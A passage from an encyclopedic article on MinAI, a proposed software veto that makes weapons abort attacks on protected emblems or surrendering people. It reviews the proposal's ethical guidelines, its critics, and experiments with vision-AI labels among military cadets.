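Galliott and Scholz want global access to MinAI code and to data such as pictures of red crosses in realistic settings, so that researchers everywhere can test and strengthen the software. Poorer countries could then afford it, and arms companies that ignored it would face moral pressure. But an enemy could practise on the same code. Devitt and colleagues would guard against sabotage by requiring developers to protect the training data from tampering, hand all of it over with the finished system, and never start from a network trained on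 unverified data.

Galliott and Scholz also want to use Article 36 reviews, the legal checks that states make on new weapons, to spread the technology. States would share data and algorithms through the reviews, and the ability to recognise and avoid protected objects might become a recommended standard. They suggest that the International Committee of the Red Cross could advise reviewers on how to assess this ability. As a precedent they cite the Saint Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states reserved the right to reach a new understanding when someone made a "precise proposition" about future improvements in weapons. The plan relies on states' goodwill, because Article 36 does not oblige them to publish their reviews or share what they learn.

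### The fourteen guidelines

The headings of the guidelines that Galliott and Scholz set out in the chapter fall into five groups, shown here with the chapter's numbers.

| Group | Guidelines |
|---|---|
| Aims | Purpose (1); positive balance of risks (2); avoiding ethical dilemmas as far as possible (3); primacy of human life (5); machines minimise innocent casualties (7) |
| Human authority | "Mixed initiative agreements" to manage armed conflict (4); commanders decide to sacrifice specific lives (6); humans on and off the loop (11) |
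| Accountability | Commanders, developers and defence departments answer for ethical weapons (8); awareness and recording of responsibility transfers (10) |
| Technical safeguards | Security (9); machine self-learning (12); fail-safe management (13) |
| Training | Military education and training (14) |

"Mixed initiative" means that people and machines share decisions. A human "on the loop" supervises a machine and can step in, while one "off the loop" cannot. The code therefore allows for weapons that act without supervision, as a MinAI missile would in its last seconds of flight.

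Most of the list appears to come from rules for self-driving cars. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by Germany's transport minister, published twenty such rules. Luetge (2017), a member of the commission, writes in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* that few if any such broad codes for automated driving had come before actual regulation.

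Thirteen of the chapter's fourteen headings match rules in the German code, in the same order, although the match for number 11 is loose. Both lists begin with purpose and a "positive balance of risks" and end with self-learning systems, a safe state in an emergency, and education. Only guideline 4, on mixed initiative, has no German counterpart. The headings do not mention the German code, but a match this long is unlikely to be a coincidence.

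Some German rules have no matching heading in the chapter. One makes the public sector responsible for licensing and monitoring the systems. Another gives the public a right to information and calls for review by an independent body. Both rules would be harder to apply to secret weapons, though they are arguably more important for such weapons.

The German rules also help explain an apparent contradiction between guideline 5, the primacy of human life, and guideline 6, which lets commanders decide to sacrifice specific lives. In the German code, the priority of human life means that a car must damage property or harm animals if that would prevent injury to people. The next rule covers choices between human lives. The commission held that engineers cannot program such choices in an ethically unquestionable way, and that a machine must not replace the judgement of a responsible driver. On that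 reading, the two guidelines are compatible, because guideline 5 ranks people above things and guideline 6 reserves choices between people for commanders.

But the move from roads to war changes the second rule. The commission said that a driver who killed one person to save several would be acting unlawfully, though perhaps not culpably. Guideline 6 turns this possible excuse into an official power to sacrifice lives. The German code forbids those who create traffic risks from sacrificing uninvolved people, whereas the law of war permits some foreseen civilian deaths if they are not excessive. "Specific lives" might refer to a commander's own soldiers, though, and that rule would be much less troubling because commanders already send soldiers into mortal danger.

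MinAI could undermine guideline 6. If a missile aborts because it detects a surrendering man while other fighters nearby are about to overrun a platoon, the software has in effect chosen between lives. The weapon would need an override during flight, as well as a list of expected emblems beforehand, to keep that choice with the commander. But an override would also let a commander ignore a correct warning.

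Two years after the chapter, Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt (2022), in *Taming the Killer Robot*, proposed eleven principles for military AI in general. They drew on civilian AI principles and on five that the American defence department had adopted. Their list, like the chapter's, covers human control, accountability, security and safe failure. It adds unjust bias, the environment, cooperation between allies' systems, and the well-being of soldiers, but has no principle on sacrificing lives. They also recommend that independent experts review the principles regularly, which partly restores the outside check in the German code.

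Galliott and colleagues say that a MinAI system meets the minimal ethical requirements of all eleven, but add that this would not make every use of it ethical. They call MinAI an architecture for autonomous weapon systems, yet in their example it cancels an attack that a human ordered. The 2018 design, in which people supply the target, is easier to defend, and the newer wording makes the difference less clear.

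### Two risks the chapter names

The first risk is "Complacency and Responsibility Transfer". Complacency matters because the safety-net argument assumes that people stay as careful as before. In the invented example, the detector misses one wrongful strike in ten, so carelessness would have to raise attempted wrongful strikes from 100 to 1,000 before as many protected sites were hit as without the detector. If the detector caught only half, doubling the attempts would cancel the benefit.

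The Kunduz strike suggests how responsibility might shift. The crew had doubts and deferred to a ground team that could not see the building. If they had also had an emblem detector, it would probably have raised no alert, and they might have taken that as the confirmation they wanted. Afterwards the crew could have blamed the software, its developers could have blamed the sensor, and the commander could have blamed both. Galliott and colleagues warned in 2022 that a problem of many hands can become one of "no hands", where nobody answers for a badly designed weapon. Guidelines 8 and 10 address this by naming who is accountable and recording each transfer of responsibility, but a record helps only if someone outside the chain of command can examine it.

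The other risk is "Denying Availability of Surrender Technology to Combatants". Devitt and colleagues suggest that soldiers could surrender by radio beacon or text message, and that such signals might have saved Iraqi lives in the 1991 Gulf War. An army that feared desertion would have reason to keep beacons from its own troops, and poor armed groups might never get them. Fighters without beacons would have to rely on a white flag or raised hands, which a weapon's camera may miss. The law protects people who surrender whether or not they carry a device, so a weapon must never treat the lack of a beacon as a sign that a person is still fighting.

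## Critics, later use and experimental evidence

Other scholars have written little about MinAI itself. The most detailed treatment is by Devitt and colleagues, who include Scholz and are developing the idea themselves. At least one later article on military AI cites the 2020 chapter in passing. The claims it cites include that AI could reduce human error in telling civilians from combatants and that a ban might favour those who ignore it. The Taiwanese translation of the 2018 article shows some military interest but is not an assessment.

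Most of the relevant criticism targets the broader claim that AI can make war more ethical. In Computer Weekly, the political theorist Elke Schwarz says the ethical justifications for military AI do not hold up, especially those for autonomous weapons. Schwarz also complains that companies selling products, and policymakers "enthralled and enamoured" with AI's potential, are drowning out calls for restraint. That complaint is relevant here because Scholz holds a post at a centre that develops military autonomy, but it has less force against software whose only function is to stop an attack.

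### Detecting a red cross and judging a situation

The objection most relevant to MinAI comes from Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations at the University of Southampton, who gave written evidence to a British parliamentary committee in March 2023. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, he discusses weapons that use machine vision to avoid protected symbols such as the red cross, or small people who may be children. Enemark does not mention Galliott, Scholz or MinAI, but the software they propose would work similarly.

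Enemark argues that such a weapon would not discriminate morally, because it detects only physical features, which are "nonmoral proxies for moral requirements". A camera can register something the size and shape of a rifle, but it takes judgement to decide what kind of person is carrying it and for what purpose. People base that judgement on ideas they have learned and their own experience.

Galliott and Scholz could accept all of this, because people have already chosen the target and judged the attack lawful before their software checks anything. The software only has to detect a fact that those people may have missed. Like a lift door that reopens when it touches a passenger, it can prevent injuries without making a moral judgement. Enemark's objection is strong against a machine that treats the shape of a rifle as sufficient reason to kill, but holding fire needs much less justification.

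The objection is harder to answer when the software has to recognise surrender. A man with his hands up may be surrendering, waving to a friend or luring his enemy closer, and telling these apart requires judging context, which Enemark says machines cannot do. Enemark also points out that in war both following a rule and breaking it can lead to a bad outcome. A missile that aborts while the enemy is overrunning a platoon would be an example.

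Enemark proposes five signs that human control of a weapon is meaningful:

- People control the critical functions, which are selecting targets and firing at them.
- They can intervene in time.
- They do not trust the AI too much.
- Someone can fairly take the blame for wrongdoing.
- The weapon's design secures this control.

MinAI does well on the first, since people select the target and launch the weapon. It does worse on the second if a missile wrongly aborts in its last seconds and nobody has time to overrule it. How well it does on the third depends on whether operators become complacent.

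One of Enemark's examples supports a veto. The Harpy is an Israeli weapon that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then crashes into the source. Enemark criticises it because it apparently cannot deactivate itself if people unexpectedly come close to the radar. A veto could add this ability, but it would have to recognise ordinary people as well as emblems. The Harpy would still choose its own targets, so a veto would not bring it under the kind of control Enemark wants.

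Enemark also argues that advocates of autonomous weapons tend to compare machines with the poor record of human soldiers rather than with how well soldiers could behave. If human conduct gets worse, the standard for machines falls too. Galliott and Scholz likewise start from the mistakes that armed forces make now, and MinAI would save fewer people in a force that made fewer mistakes.

### Restraint that the law does not require

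In *Programmed to Obey*, the legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons obey the law better than soldiers do. They start from the fact that IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. A soldier may therefore decline a lawful shot out of pity, on principle or on a whim. Their best-known example is George Orwell, who, while fighting in the Spanish Civil War, did not shoot a half-dressed enemy soldier running along a trench holding up his trousers.

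Shany and Shereshevsky argue that an autonomous weapon would use all the force the law allows against every lawful target it found, so more people would die. They are also concerned with dignity. They think it matters to people on both sides that the outcome is still open and that the attacker might have a change of heart. Once a machine has taken over the decision, neither the people who deployed it nor its targets can hope for that.

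This does little to weaken the case for MinAI as Galliott and Scholz described it in 2018. Shany and Shereshevsky defend only the freedom to hold fire, which MinAI leaves in place. But MinAI would not have saved Orwell's soldier, who was not surrendering, showed no sign of a wound and wore no emblem. The person giving the order would still have to choose to spare someone like him.

However, the software might make soldiers less likely to spare people whom the law does not protect. A soldier who knows that the weapon checks for protected people may treat its failure to detect any as a reason to fire, and stop asking whether to spare the target. Neither the 2018 article nor the argument in *Programmed to Obey* addresses this possibility, and the effect would be hard to measure because armed forces rarely record the lawful shots that soldiers decide not to take.

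The argument applies in full if engineers put MinAI into a weapon that finds its own targets, as Galliott and two other co-authors seemed to allow in 2022. That weapon would still attack every lawful target not on its list of exceptions. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that their case would be weaker if autonomous weapons could imitate human restraint or dramatically reduced suffering. But they doubt that programmed mercy would fully answer their objection, because an algorithm would have determined it in advance.

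### Athena AI as an adviser

The closest practical counterpart to MinAI is Athena AI, a tool developed with Scholz's centre. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a commercially available system that combines computer vision, decision support and a screen display. This kind of vision AI detects and tracks objects and labels them as, for example, a building, a vehicle or a person. It can only label the kinds of object in its digital library.

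In 2022 Scholz and others published a case study of how they had built ethics into the tool's development. Because they were describing their own project, the study is better evidence of how they worked than of whether the tool prevents mistakes.

Athena AI advises people, whereas MinAI would act inside the weapon. If Athena AI labels a building as a hospital, the operator can still order the strike, but a MinAI missile that unexpectedly recognised the same hospital would abort. An advisory system can therefore reduce harm only if it changes people's decisions, and until recently there was almost no evidence on whether such systems do.

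### The shooting experiments

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested this in 2024 with cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy. An Australian Army research scheme funded the work. The researchers added text labels to video to imitate the output of a tool like Athena AI, but did not run Athena AI.

Each participant played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon 500 metres from a checkpoint, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. According to the briefing, civilians in the area also carried weapons, and participants could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. They watched clips of about 20 seconds, moving a crosshair with a mouse, and either clicked to shoot or let the clip finish.

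The researchers filmed two series of 12 clips. In the first, a person in military or civilian clothes, holding a rifle or a camera, comes out of a cabin and approaches a colleague. In the second, a man or a woman holding a gun or a phone walks past a colleague. Every combination appeared with a correct label, an incorrect label and no label. The researchers counted it as correct to shoot anyone with a rifle or gun and to spare anyone with a camera or phone. Each cadet judged six clips from each series in random order.

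The first round, in August, had 54 participants, and the labels made no difference. The researchers suspected that the footage was so clear that nobody needed help, so in September they showed darker, blurred versions to 27 other cadets.

| | Clearer footage | Darker, blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 27 |
| Correct decisions overall | 77.6% | 69.4% |
| With correct labels | 78.6% | 69.4% |
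| With no labels | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| With incorrect labels | 75.9% | 72.2% |

The last three rows almost certainly cover both series of clips, because their figures average out to the overall rates. The researchers attribute these rows to the first series alone.

The researchers used logistic regression to estimate the separate effect of each feature of a clip on the odds of a correct decision. The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round or either series. In the blurred clips, participants did slightly better with incorrect labels than with correct ones, probably by chance.

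The object the person held mattered far more. With an incorrect label, the model's estimated chance of a correct decision in the clearer clips of the first series is 94 percent for a person in military clothing with a rifle, but only 32 percent for the same person with a camera. In the blurred clips, the estimates fall to 87 and 20 percent. Participants would therefore usually have shot the person with the camera. They made far fewer mistakes when the person held a phone. The researchers attribute the errors to the camera's unusual shape, and had chosen it because soldiers encounter unfamiliar objects in war.

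These estimates conflict with the figures the researchers give to support another conclusion, that participants hesitated to pull the trigger. They report that in the clearer round participants decided correctly 96.1 percent of the time when they should have held fire, but only 68.9 percent when they should have shot. If armed and unarmed people appeared equally often, as the design implies, overall accuracy would have been about 82.5 percent, not 77.6 percent.

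The numbers fit much better if 96.1 percent of decisions to hold fire and 68.9 percent of decisions to shoot were correct. On that reading, the cadets fired in about two-thirds of the clearer clips, and shot roughly 40 percent of the unarmed people in those clips and about half of those in the blurred ones. They were therefore too quick to shoot, which matters because MinAI is meant to prevent wrongful shots.

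In the clearer round, about half of the cadets said that correct labels had not affected them. In the blurred round, 37.7 percent said correct labels had a positive effect, and 45.2 percent said incorrect ones had a negative effect. The cadets felt more influenced than their decisions showed. Most were also confident that they had decided correctly, even when they were wrong. Many reported that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake.

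That distrust was reasonable, because the labels were right only half the time, which is no better than a coin toss when the choice is between armed and unarmed. The briefing had also warned participants that labels could be wrong. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to very unreliable advice. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest setting the reliability at 80 percent in future tests.

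The sample was also too small to rule out a useful effect. Each type of label covered about 216 decisions in the first round and 108 in the second. Even if all the decisions were independent, the margin of error on the difference between correct and incorrect labels would be about 8 percentage points in the first round and 12 in the second. The experiment might therefore have missed the effect of a tool that prevented one wrongful shot in twenty, though such a tool could be well worth having.

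The setting was also easier than war. Some participants found the clips slow and repetitive, and they had time to study each person without help. Only four of the 81 had combat experience. The researchers therefore limit their finding to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see. Within those limits, they conclude that some of the fear of vision AI is premature and some of the hope may be unfounded. An earlier pilot study had suggested that labels have some influence, but these experiments did not confirm it.

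### What the results mean for an automatic veto

If soldiers ignore good advice when they are sure of themselves, that is a reason to put the check inside the weapon, as Galliott and Scholz propose, because a veto works whether or not the soldier believes it. The cadets who shot people with cameras were mostly confident, so a label was unlikely to stop them, but a reliable veto could have.

But a veto also removes the human check on the software's mistakes. Participants in the experiment could ignore a wrong label. If the labels had instead controlled the trigger, blocking every shot at a person labelled as unarmed, participants would have needed an override to fire. With labels that were wrong half the time, the weapon would have blocked half of the justified shots, leaving the gunner's colleagues exposed, and still allowed half of the wrongful ones.

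MinAI in its 2018 form would not have helped the people with cameras, because they were not surrendering and the researchers did not include protected emblems among the features they varied. To protect them, the software would have to distinguish a strange camera from a rifle, which the cadets often failed to do. The experiment therefore resembles the cases in Afghanistan where soldiers mistook civilians for fighters more than it resembles the hospital strikes MinAI is meant to prevent.

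The results also do not settle whether a veto would make soldiers careless. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues distinguish two errors that come from relying too much on machines: following wrong advice (commission) and failing to act because the machine gave no warning (omission). MinAI risks errors of omission. The clips without labels did not test for these, because they showed plain footage rather than footage that a detector had checked without giving a warning. Complacency would also probably take months of using a dependable system to develop, and these sessions lasted about 20 minutes.

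Some unlawful killings involve no mistake about the victim. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues cite the 2020 Brereton Report, an official inquiry that found credible evidence that 25 Australian personnel were involved in unlawfully killing 39 civilians or prisoners in Afghanistan. MinAI is supposed to protect prisoners, but it could have saved them only if the army had fitted it to the killers' weapons and the killers had been unable to switch it off.

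### An emblem that more sensors can detect

Another way to prevent attacks on medical units is to improve the emblem that marks them. In *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023) point out that crews often launch weapons from so far away that they may be unable to see an emblem at the point of impact. The researchers, from the German armed forces' university in Hamburg and staff college, propose an emblem that works across several frequencies, so that a weapon could detect it with more than an ordinary camera. The weapon would then destroy itself or prompt a human to abort the attack.

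The first response, self-destruction, is effectively MinAI, while the second, asking a human, leaves the decision to them, as Athena AI does. Asking is safer if the emblem may be false, but it requires a working radio link and enough time for an answer. A weapon might ask first and destroy itself if no reply came.

An emblem that stood out in infrared or on radar would give the software something to detect, which the cloth flag at Kunduz probably did not. Better software alone cannot fix that weakness, but the emblem is useless unless weapons are designed to detect it, so the two proposals complement each other.

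Hinck and colleagues also want to protect wounded soldiers, which is harder than marking a hospital. A device would have to start signalling after the injury and stop if the soldier began shooting again. An unconscious soldier could not switch it on, but if it switched on automatically, say after a fall, it might protect a soldier who had only stumbled.

Enemies could also copy the new emblem, as they can copy a red cross. A signal that more sensors can detect would reveal the hospital's location to every army nearby, including one that bombs hospitals on purpose. The emblem would protect medical units only after governments agreed on a common standard and built detectors for it into their weapons, and the units had the equipment.
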